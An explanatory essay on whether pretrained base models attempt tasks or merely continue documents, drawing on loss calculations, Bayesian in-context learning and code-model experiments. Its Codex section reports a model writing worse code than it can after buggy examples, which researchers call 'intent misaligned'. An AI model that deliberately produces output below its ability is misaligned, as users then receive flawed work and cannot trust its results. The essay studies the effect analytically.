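# Do pretrained base models attempt tasks or only continue documents?

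## What is a base model, and what would it mean for one to attempt a task?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of a text. It has had no later training to follow instructions, please raters or solve problems for reward. Companies build chatbots from base models, and researchers also study base models directly, often by testing them on arithmetic, logic or programming. The scores are hard to interpret because a base model that answers a question badly may have failed to find a good answer, or it may have correctly predicted that a text of this kind would continue with a bad one.

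A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often more than a hundred thousand. Given any stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It learns this next-token prediction during pretraining, the long first phase of training. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and computer code, and at each position adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Nobody marks the text for accuracy, so a false sentence shapes the weights the same way as a true one.

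A user gets text from the model by supplying an opening, called the prompt. Software picks a next token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, runs the model on the longer text and repeats. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a wrong answer to a question has probability 0.6 and the right one 0.4. At temperature one, the right answer appears four times in ten. At 0.5 it appears about three times in ten, and at zero it never appears, because the software always takes the most probable token. A model that answers wrongly at temperature zero may therefore have given the right answer a probability of nearly one half. Low temperatures are common in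 testing. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on a base model with 30 billion parameters, describes coding tests run at 0.2 and all other base-model tests run at zero.

A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), developers at the AI company Anthropic write the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points out that in instruction training, the text after the marker that opens the assistant's turn is always a successful response. A good answer is therefore also the likely next text for a post-trained model, but pretraining does not guarantee this for a base model.

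### What a base model does with a question

On the web, a question may appear at the top of a forum thread, in a list of exam questions, or in a textbook above a worked solution. A base model given only a question may therefore continue with an answer, or with the kind of confident mistake a forum user would make. It may also continue with more questions, because training data may contain lists of questions, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes.

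*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) includes samples from base models prompted for an original and creative solution to the troubles of Clara, a pre-med student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. Google's Gemma-3-12B added that good ideas would earn partial credit and that creativity would count. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B added another question about how Clara could decide what to do. Neither offered Clara any help, but both continuations would fit on an assignment sheet. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B produced a line about enticing donors, which is harder to explain. When a coding prompt ended with the symbols that close a block of code, base models frequently returned nothing, probably because those symbols often come at the end of a document in the training data. The researchers had to remove the symbols to get any code to grade.

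*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026), a report on a family of models with up to 120 billion parameters, includes a sample whose prompt spelled out "umbrella" letter by letter and then began on "necessary", stopping after n, e, c. The model correctly finished the spelling, which was the only task in the prompt, then switched to Telugu and started counting the letters in a place-name. Shravan's explanation is that a base model continues the statistical structure of its prompt, and that this one had learned many scripts and tasks, with nothing to hold it to one of them.

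Base models differ widely in how often they answer a question rather than continue the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several base models on 500 competition-style maths questions with no surrounding text. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output answered the question or only continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". Putting the question inside a conversation between a user and an assistant made the Llama and DeepSeek models answer more often.

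Chance also affects how a base model responds, even when the model and prompt format are fixed. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) analyses 2,000 responses sampled from the base model Olmo-3-7B on 500 maths problems. Responses that opened with a paragraph break, after which the next word was nearly always "Okay", were correct 72% of the time. The other responses were correct 29% of the time, and the subset that began with a new line and the word "Problem" was correct about 1% of the time. A response that begins with "Problem" has presumably started a new exercise, so its score is little guide to how hard the original one was. The comparison is observational and does not prove that "Okay" causes better answers, although responses that opened with a paragraph break also did better than the others on the same problems.

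### The continuation reading and the attempt reading

One explanation of such outputs, the continuation reading, is that a base model produces the text that would probably come next, whether or not it is correct. Chan and colleagues state this view most clearly. They argue that pretraining optimises for plausible text, so any correct reasoning in the output is incidental, and researchers have no warrant for treating the outputs as "bona fide attempts" at an answer. They imagine a model that continues a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explains why C is incorrect, as a textbook might when it warns students about a common mistake. A grading program that reads only the letter would record an error. The example is hypothetical, but they found passages in a real pretraining corpus that deliberately demonstrate faulty reasoning, including one on a common mistake with supply and demand.

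The attempt reading holds that a model's output is at least sometimes explained by its being directed at solving the task. The best argument for this reading starts from what prediction requires. Marks and colleagues give the example of a text that contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. To continue that text well, a model needs the procedure for multiplying large numbers, since it cannot have memorised every product. If the model runs the procedure and outputs 9,716, it seems natural to say that it did so because 9,716 is the answer.

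A defender of the continuation reading can accept all of this and add that the model computes the product only where the text is likely to continue with a correct product. Marks and colleagues compare a base model to an author who has to model the characters in a story. They gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the continuation, David protected his own ambitions by giving her a lukewarm reference. David has a goal in the story, but it doesn't follow that the model shares it. Perhaps the person solving 347 × 28 is also a character, in which case the attempt is the character's and not the model's.

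Both readings predict 9,716 on a clean worked solution, so telling them apart requires cases where the likely text and the correct text differ. Suppose a prompt is laid out like a forum thread and asks why summer is warmer than winter, and most people on such forums reply that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. (The real cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis.) The continuation reading predicts that the model will give the wrong answer about as often as forum users do. It also predicts that putting a textbook heading above the same question will bring out the right answer, even though the heading contains no hint about astronomy, and that models better at prediction will reproduce the forum's mistake more faithfully. If the attempt reading holds here, the model should give the tilt of the axis whenever it can work that out, whoever the supposed writer is. Its errors should occur mainly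 on difficult questions and become rarer as models improve.

We can learn very little from a single wrong answer, because the attempt reading is only the view that base models sometimes attempt tasks. The evidence has to come from patterns across many prompts, such as those in experiments where researchers plant bugs in a program and then let a model continue it.

Whether a base model attempts tasks does not depend on whether it is conscious. "It moved its rook to force mate" is a good explanation of a chess program's move whether or not the program feels anything. The dispute over base models is likewise about which explanation fits their outputs and predicts new ones. Chan and colleagues set aside the debate over whether language models can genuinely reason. What would make an output count as directed at a task is itself a philosophical question.

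### Performance and capability

Performance is what a model does in a particular test, while capability is what it can do under some conditions, whether or not the test supplies them. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports an example from the preparation of training data. The developers trained two versions of a model on the same conversations, one with and one without the special tokens that chatbots use to mark turns. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the version trained without the tokens scored 49.43 and the version trained with them scored zero. The drop came mainly because the second version kept emitting the special tokens in its answers and the grading program couldn't parse them, not because the model had lost the ability to do arithmetic.

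A low score from a base model is always ambiguous. On the attempt reading, the model tried and got the answer wrong, which is fair evidence of inability. On the continuation reading, the prompt may have resembled the sort of document in which a bad answer, or no answer, comes next. Chan and colleagues call this the "instruction-following confound" and conclude that nobody can infer what a base model is unable to do without first establishing that it was following the instruction. The practical response is elicitation, the search for conditions that bring out a model's best performance. *No Second Run*, for example, tests each checkpoint of its model in several formats and takes the highest score on each benchmark as an estimate of the checkpoint's capability.

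High scores are safer evidence, though Chan and colleagues doubt some of those as well. They told 13 base models that if Ann had lunch then Sam made dinner, and that Ann had lunch, and let the models complete the sentence after "Therefore". The valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. A second version of the prompt said that Sam made dinner instead of that Ann had lunch, which doesn't establish whether Ann had lunch. Across 7,600 pairs of prompts like these, most of the models usually gave the valid conclusion in the first version and the invalid one, such as "Ann had lunch", in the second. They could do this without logic by outputting the name that had appeared only once and then copying the words that followed it. If the test had included only the valid version, the models would have appeared to be reasoning logically.

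The result shows that validity makes little difference to the output in this format. It is weaker evidence against the view that the model is attempting the task, because people commit the same fallacy even when they are trying hard to reason. Chan and colleagues reply, correctly, that calling the output a fallacy assumes the model was aiming at a valid conclusion, but calling the output indifferent to validity assumes that it was not.

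### Instruction-style text in recent base models

The two readings would be easier to compare on a model trained only on ordinary documents, but few recent models are trained that way. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the announcement of a 400-billion-parameter model, says, "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in."

*Olmo 3* documents this in unusual detail. After the main phase of pretraining, the developers trained the base model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected text. Question-and-answer data made up 13.9% of that mixture, step-by-step reasoning traces 8.3%, and instructions with responses 6.1%, so more than a quarter of it showed tasks with their solutions. The developers included this material to prepare the model for post-training, but it also helped the base model itself. In a comparison on an earlier mixture, leaving out the reasoning traces and instructions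 lowered base-model scores in every category, including maths, which fell from 48.7 to 43.1.

Other developers have gone further. In *No Second Run*, question-and-answer text makes up 10% of the data in the later part of the main training and 32% in a short stage after it. Shravan's 120-billion-parameter model had a separate training run on questions and answers that trained it to predict only the answers, so it falls outside the strict definition of a base model, even though Shravan calls it one. *FineInstructions* (2026) turned ordinary documents into instruction-and-answer pairs, about three per document, and pretrained small models on the pairs.

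The two readings are harder to tell apart in such models. If questions in the training data usually come with good answers, a good answer is the likely continuation, so both readings predict one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 answered every bare question because its developers pretrained it on questions and answers joined into single texts. This is unconfirmed, but the developers of the maths versions are known to have used question-and-answer pairs in pretraining. Chan and colleagues grant that the line between base and post-trained models has become fuzzy, but point out that pretraining data still contains plenty of wrong answers, which developers deliberately leave out of post-training data.

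Question-and-answer data can also produce strange failures. When asked to recommend something for dinner, an early version of the model in *No Second Run* switched to a multiple-choice quiz on whether a sentence made sense, then solved it. The developers traced the behaviour to a question-and-answer collection that contained many such quizzes. In that instance the model seems to have been continuing a document rather than attempting the task it was given, since the source of the text is known and the text has nothing to do with dinner.

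Arcee AI released TrueBase, an early checkpoint of its model, for researchers who want to study a base model trained without instruction data. TrueBase was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. Some of that text was very probably written by other models, since more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens in the full training set are synthetic.

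## Does the training objective reward the right answer or the likely one?

Pretraining rewards the likely answer. The right answer earns a better score only where the text is likely to contain it.

The score is the cross-entropy loss, which training tries to lower. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. The costs add up over a text, because the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define the loss as an average over the training distribution, which written out as a sum is

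L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here p(x) is how often the text x occurs in the training distribution, q(x) is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over every possible text. The formula also works for a single prompt, where x is a possible continuation.

Take the forum thread that asks why summer is warmer than winter, and suppose that 70% of such threads continue with the wrong answer (the Earth is closer to the sun) and 30% with the right one. A model that gives the wrong answer probability q has an average loss of

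−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero. That happens when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 0.61. A model that was certain of the right answer would have an infinite loss. A model that gave the right answer 90% of the time would have a loss of 1.64, so further training on these threads would make it give the right answer less often.

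The same holds for any distribution. The difference L(q) − L(p) equals −Σ p(x) log(q(x)/p(x)). Since log z is never greater than z − 1, the sum Σ p(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) is at most Σ (q(x) − p(x)), which is at most zero because p sums to one and q sums to at most one. The difference is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are equal. So the best possible model matches the true distribution of text, including the errors in that text.

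No real model reaches that minimum, but Kalai and colleagues argue that base models should still be well calibrated. If a model gave too much probability, overall, to the statements it rated most likely, shrinking those probabilities by one common factor would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple adjustment. Consistent with this, GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice options before reinforcement learning closely matched how often those options were correct. But people usually publish such questions with the right answers, so the likely text is mostly also the correct text. On the forum thread, an ideal predictor would be well calibrated about what people post, and would therefore give high probability to false claims about astronomy.

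### Working out who is writing

The chance of a wrong answer depends on who is writing, and a prompt contains evidence about that. A predictor that uses this evidence well follows a mixture formula:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(continuation | author, prompt) × P(author | prompt)

The sum is over kinds of author. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each kind given the prompt is proportional to how common that kind is, multiplied by the probability that an author of that kind would write the prompt.

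Suppose 80% of the authors in a collection of code are careful and put a bug in 5% of their functions, while 20% are careless and put a bug in 40%. Given no earlier code, the ideal predictor writes a bug with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12.

Now suppose the prompt contains three clean functions. A careful author writes three clean functions with probability 0.95³ = 0.857 and a careless one with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Weighted by how common each type of author is, these probabilities become 0.686 and 0.043, so the chance that the author is careless falls from 20% to 0.043/0.729, or about 6%. The chance of a bug in the next function is then 0.941 × 0.05 + 0.059 × 0.40, or about 7%.

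If 80% of authors are careful and have bugs in 5% of their functions, and the other 20% are careless and have bugs in 40%, the probability that an author is careful and writes three buggy functions in a row is 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.0001. The probability that an author is careless and does so is 0.2 × 0.4³ = 0.0128. After three buggy functions, there is therefore a 99.2% chance that the author is careless, and about a 40% chance that the next function has a bug.

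A weaker predictor that cannot tell the authors apart stays at 12% throughout. One that can learn only from the latest function falls in between:

| Code so far | Ideal predictor | Uses only the latest function | Cannot tell authors apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Three clean functions | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| Three buggy functions | 40% | 28% | 12% |

The gap between clean and buggy contexts grows from zero to 19 points and then to 33 as the predictor improves. Training rewards this growth because it lowers the loss. The predictor that ignores the earlier functions has an average loss of 0.367 when predicting whether the fourth function will contain a bug, while the ideal predictor's is 0.336.

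The calculation doesn't limit the ideal predictor's skill at programming. It might be able to write every function correctly and still produce bugs 40% of the time, because careless authors produce them that often. OpenAI reported this kind of gap between ability and output in its early code model Codex, and the gap grew with model size. The percentages assume sampling at temperature one. A low temperature would remove many of the bugs, since even careless authors write more clean functions than buggy ones.

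The example also simplifies by assuming that authors come in two fixed kinds and that bugs are independent once the author is known. In a debugging tutorial, three buggy functions might make a corrected one more likely, and an ideal predictor would account for that too.

### Do real models predict this way?

The mixture account goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits as the first paper to interpret in-context learning this way. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its prompt, with no change to its weights. Xie and colleagues wanted to explain why GPT-3, an early base model, could be given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then supply the right nationality for Marie Curie, although nobody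 had trained it to learn from examples.

Their formula has the same form as the one above, with an integral instead of a sum and a hidden "concept" in place of the author. A concept is whatever makes a document coherent, such as the usual order of a biography, from name to nationality to occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict the rest of a document, and it can do the same with a list of examples. Such a list is an odd document, because biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of text, that predictions still become as good as possible as examples accumulate, provided each example reveals more about the concept than the jumps obscure.

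They also trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, when transitions between tokens were random, and when the prompt used a concept absent from training. These failures fit the theory, in which the model uses the prompt to select among concepts it has already learned. In a result that goes beyond the theory, two transformers (the standard design for language models) had the same loss on held-out text, but the larger got 85% of the prompts right and the smaller 81%, so loss alone doesn't determine how well a model uses its prompt.

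Later experiments with specially trained models support the account. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer on an equal mixture of two families of numerical problems, for which the researchers could calculate the ideal Bayesian prediction exactly. The transformer's predictions matched that ideal almost perfectly. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found two Bayesian strategies across three settings. One predicts as if the current task were among those seen in training, and the other as if it came from the wider population from which those tasks were drawn. Models moved between the two as the variety of tasks and the amount of training changed. Models need not carry out Bayes' rule explicitly, because training can build a shortcut that gives approximately the same predictions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

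The evidence from ordinary language models is more mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that base models and their post-trained versions gave to "heads" as the next word in sentences about coin flips. The base models started with a bias towards heads, and telling them that the coin had a different bias made almost no difference. But showing them a series of flips changed their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that older flips counted for less. If code models discount old evidence similarly, they should fall somewhere between the ideal predictor in the table and the one that uses only the latest function.

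Gupta and colleagues also tested a family of base models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The larger models were no better at learning from the flips, and perhaps slightly worse. This counts somewhat against the prediction that the gap grows with skill, though a sequence of coin flips gives a large model little chance to use what it has learned about authors.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reject the Bayesian account. They test whether a model's predictions stay the same on average when its own outputs are added to the prompt, as a Bayesian predictor's would. Suppose the ideal predictor in the code example writes one function and adds it to the prompt. There is a 12% chance that the function is buggy, which would raise the chance of a bug in the next one to 28.3%. There is an 88% chance that it is clean, which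 would lower that chance to 9.8%. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is still 12%. In simple synthetic tasks, Falck and colleagues found that models including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4 violated this condition in some settings. The models' predictions stayed stable over short stretches of their own output but drifted over longer ones.

This rules out exact Bayesian inference, which was never a reasonable expectation for a trained network. The rougher claim that a prompt full of errors makes more errors likely could still be true. But ideal prediction doesn't explain why a model's error rate would climb steadily as it reads its own output.

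### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting human text can take more ability than writing it. He asks readers to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet, which probably includes a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it. With large primes it will fail, but the loss would still reward any improvement.

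Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a model has to predict the results without having run it. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model must predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Predicting a person's mistakes also doesn't require being as error-prone as that person. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* compares models to an actress who plays someone so well that she makes exactly his errors.

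Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disputed its claim that predicting text is a harder task than being a human. They pointed out that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to rebut the idea that training on human text cannot produce superhuman abilities. Another commenter saw no reason to think that real networks could become good enough at prediction for the argument to matter. That objection is less convincing now, but it remains true that we can't tell what a network will learn just from what the loss rewards.

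The narrower claim is sound, and it weakens one part of the continuation reading. Chan and colleagues call correct reasoning in a base model's output incidental, but for the list of primes and the worked solution to 347 × 28, the only plausible continuation is the correct one, so the loss rewards correctness in those cases.

A model that can work out the correct answer isn't necessarily trying to be correct in general. If a child always forgets to carry on a page of homework, and the next sum is 47 + 38, the likely answer is 75. A good predictor will use its knowledge of column addition to produce 75, just as it would use that knowledge to produce 85 in a textbook. The document determines whether the model's answer is correct. One could still say that the model attempts the sum in the textbook, but then whether it attempts a task depends on the prompt. That is a weaker claim than that a base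 model tries to answer the questions people give it.

The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that emphasising next-token prediction confuses levels, because at the level where an AI predicts tokens, a human brain predicts sensations. This is a fair reply to the claim that a system trained to predict can't do anything else. But it gives no reason to think that base models attempt tasks, since two systems that both learn by prediction can differ in every other way.

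### When the correct answer is an unlikely sentence

Language models have favoured likely text even when a prompt asks for something exact. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested this with tasks that have a single correct answer. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The difficulty of decoding a message should not depend on what it says. The researchers used ordinary sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and improbable ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 did far better on the ordinary ones, in this and other tasks:

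| Task | GPT-4's accuracy, probable answer | GPT-4's accuracy, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common on the web, and less than 3% for every other shift. Several models could apply the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit but did poorly on a similar formula with no special use.

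McCoy and colleagues had predicted these results from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given the input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). When a model decodes perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second has no effect. When it decodes imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the model tends to choose the more probable sentence. For example, GPT-4 turned "their names were chanted" into "their names were changed", and when it failed to decode a message with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

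The five models in the main experiments were post-trained, so the results apply to base models only by inference. Two smaller models scored zero on most tasks in preliminary tests. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that next-word prediction shaped the models more than instruction training did because it made up much more of their training. They also note that any statistical model of text would probably show the same sensitivity.

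A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The rarity of a task, however, mostly no longer affected accuracy. o1 was as accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words as from the first letters, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. But when the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

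These figures are out of date. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot in May 2026. The older results still show how training on likely text can affect a task where likelihood is irrelevant. They don't show models imitating bad authors, because in a document that presents a coded message and its translation, the likely continuation is the correct translation, and an ideal predictor would supply it. GPT-4 fell back on likely sentences because it couldn't decode well enough.

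### Imitated errors and errors of inability

An imitated error is one that an ideal predictor would also make, because the text is likely to contain it. An error of inability occurs when the correct answer is the likely text but the model fails to predict it. Kalai and colleagues describe the first kind as "garbage in, garbage out", because base models repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories from their training data. Most of their analysis concerns errors that would occur even if every training text were true.

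They compare generating a statement with the easier job of deciding whether a given statement is valid. For a base model trained on error-free text, they prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − small corrections

where the misclassification rate is how often the model's own probabilities fail to separate valid statements from errors. The corrections are small when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model is well calibrated. Take the birthday of someone the training data never mentions. No classifier can do better than chance at telling the true date from a false one, so the misclassification rate is about one half and the error rate is close to one. A fact that appears only once is hardly safer. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

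Other errors come from the limits of the model. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Some problems, such as breaking a good cipher, are too hard for any practical computer.

A better predictor should make fewer errors of inability but not fewer imitated errors. A prompt that suggests a more reliable author should reduce imitated errors. That prompt cannot supply a birthday the model never learned, though it might help with a sum by making worked steps more likely.

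One failure can also lead to the other. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, explaining an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, describes ChatGPT analyzing a chess game and stating that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the first error comes from inability. The model then continues as if the statement were true, as a chess book would, and its later moves make no sense on the actual board.

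## Do code models write worse code when the code before it has bugs?

In a 2021 experiment, OpenAI's code model Codex solved fewer programming problems when the prompt contained buggy solutions to other problems than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Both results fit the view that base models only continue documents. Other code models also make more errors when the code before has bugs, although some seem to overlook the earlier bug rather than imitate it.

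Code is a convenient subject because researchers can check an answer by running it, and because the public history of software projects records many mistakes and their corrections. Codex was also a base model. OpenAI made it by further training a version of GPT, its general language model, on public code from GitHub. That training was also next-token prediction, and Codex was not trained to follow instructions.

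### The Codex experiment

The problems came from HumanEval, a set of introductory programming exercises. Each has a docstring describing what the function should do, a reference solution, and a set of tests. OpenAI's researchers used 158 of these problems, and for the first 30 in alphabetical order they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug.

Each prompt had three solved examples from those 30, either all correct or all buggy, followed by the docstring of a new problem. In another condition, the prompt had no examples. The researchers sampled Codex's answers at temperature 0.2 and never included a problem among its own examples.

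One of the buggy examples takes two planet names and should return the planets between them. The code works if the first planet is the one closer to the sun. Given Earth and Mercury, it returns nothing, although the docstring gives Venus as the answer.

Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones. It also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. Adding the comment "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" before the new problem helped a little but did not close the gap between buggy and correct examples.

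Correct examples may help partly by showing the model what format to use, which could explain why Codex did worse without them. But buggy examples show the same format, so format can't explain why Codex did worse with them than with correct ones. The continuation reading can explain this difference, because three buggy functions in a row are evidence of a careless author.

The low temperature makes the result more striking. Suppose a single token decides whether a function has a bug, and the buggy token has a probability of 0.4 and the correct one 0.6. At temperature 0.2, the model picks the buggy token only about 12% of the time. Examples that made bugs only slightly more probable would therefore hardly have changed the score. So in many of the problems that Codex got wrong because of the buggy examples, a wrong token had probably become about as likely as the right one, or more likely.

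Larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. The result is therefore not inverse scaling, which *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) defines as worse performance on a task with increased scale. The difference between scores after correct examples and scores after buggy ones did grow with model size, but some of that growth is unavoidable. A model that solves 3% of problems after correct examples can lose at most three points, while a model that solves 30% can lose thirty.

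### Was Codex capable of better?

OpenAI's researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned, and they gave definitions to support this. They count a model as capable of a task even if the ability is latent. It is enough that a better prompt, a little further training or some change to the model's internals would bring out an ability it already has, or that the model can do another task that requires this one.

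"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" calls a model "intent misaligned" if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and it is capable both of outputting A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned under this definition. It wrote fewer bugs after correct examples than after buggy ones, so it was capable of writing better code than it did after buggy ones. They also considered it capable of distinguishing users who want correct code from users who don't, because they assumed that a little further training would teach it to detect the instruction to write correct code. Despite both capabilities, it still wrote more bugs after buggy examples.

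The weakest step is the assumption about detecting the instruction, which the researchers did not test. This assumption also makes the condition very easy to meet, because a little further training can teach a model to detect almost any phrase. The researchers admitted in a footnote that their definition has "various problems and subtleties".

Despite its name, the definition doesn't require a model to have intentions, because it mentions only outputs and capabilities. An ideal text predictor would meet the definition, because it would continue buggy code with more bugs no matter how well it could program. So the conclusion that Codex was misaligned is compatible with the view that it only continues documents. The researchers came close to that view themselves, since they thought it unclear how far Codex could have intent but found it "better described as 'trying' to continue the prompt"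 than as trying to help the user.

From this description, they predicted that Codex would complete confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, however well it could write. They also expected it to introduce some flaws after fairly good code, since good programmers make mistakes too. A related model that OpenAI trained to write docstrings shows the same tendency. Its outputs included "I just found this function online" and a complaint that a test was badly written and the solution was someone else's. Programmers do write such things, but neither makes sense as an attempt to describe a function.

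Another possible explanation of the main result is that the buggy examples were so unlike Codex's training data that it could not write good code after them. OpenAI's researchers thought this was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had designed their bugs to be common ones, such as a loop that stops one step too early or a single mistyped character.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Each bug may be common, but it is uncommon to see three exercises in a row whose solutions contradict their clear docstrings. At least one of the buggy examples isn't subtle either. It appears in a sample prompt that OpenAI published, and it ends with a line that isn't valid Python. A better test would have included examples that were correct but equally strange. If those had lowered the score as much as the bugs did, confusion would be the more likely explanation.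 It would also help to know whether Codex's new bugs resembled the planted ones, which we can't tell from a count of solved problems.

### Bugs in the function being completed

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bug inside the function the model had to finish. They took reference solutions to HumanEval problems, replaced one operator with its opposite (such as a plus with a minus) and cut the program off at a later line. They kept only changes that made the original program fail a test, which left 1,896 buggy partial programs.

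The models were two sizes each of CodeGen, which learned by next-token prediction, and InCoder, which also learned to fill gaps in the middle of code. The researchers gave every model the problem description, sampled 100 completions for each opening and calculated the chance that a single completion would pass all the tests:

| Model | Correct opening | No opening | Buggy opening |
|---|---|---|---|
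| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

A buggy opening led to worse results than no opening. The same was true when Dinh and colleagues used real mistakes from programs that contest websites had rejected and the same user had later corrected. On these problems, the larger CodeGen model solved 37.8% after a correct opening, 8.6% with almost none of the program supplied, and 4.3% after a buggy opening.

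These large drops are weak evidence that the models imitate errors, because the bug is part of the program being tested and the model can't go back and change it. The finished program will usually fail unless the rest of the code compensates for the bug. In the Codex experiment, the bugs were in other functions, so Codex could still write a correct function.

Dinh and colleagues inspected the larger CodeGen model's failures by hand. In 90% of them, the model had failed to react to the bug, and its common completions were the same as those it gave after the correct opening. It wrote the right ending for a program with a plus sign, but the bug had changed the plus to a minus. The researchers suspect that the model is insensitive to such small changes or defaults to patterns common in its training data.

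The continuation reading is also consistent with this result. A programmer who types the wrong operator without noticing will carry on as if the line were correct, so a good predictor of programmers would do the same. But a model that failed to detect the minus sign would produce identical text, so the experiment doesn't favour either explanation. It does count against the idea that these models reliably work towards a program that meets the description, because a model that did so and detected the bug would change its plan.

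Sometimes the models did write different code after an altered line. In one case, the researchers had changed a "not equal" to an "equal", and the model reorganised the rest of the function so that it still worked. In another, a function was meant to report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and the altered line subtracted deposits instead of adding them. The larger CodeGen model ended the function differently than it had after the correct line, but the function still failed a test with two deposits and no withdrawals.

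The researchers also tried to repair the openings before completion. They looked for the token whose probability fell furthest below that of the model's top prediction at that position, and had InCoder rewrite the line containing it. The larger CodeGen model then solved 24.9% of the HumanEval problems, up from 3.1%. A language model's probabilities can evidently help locate bugs that a model does not fix when it simply continues the code. But the method sometimes rewrites good lines, which lowered the score on correct openings from 54.9% to 49.6%.

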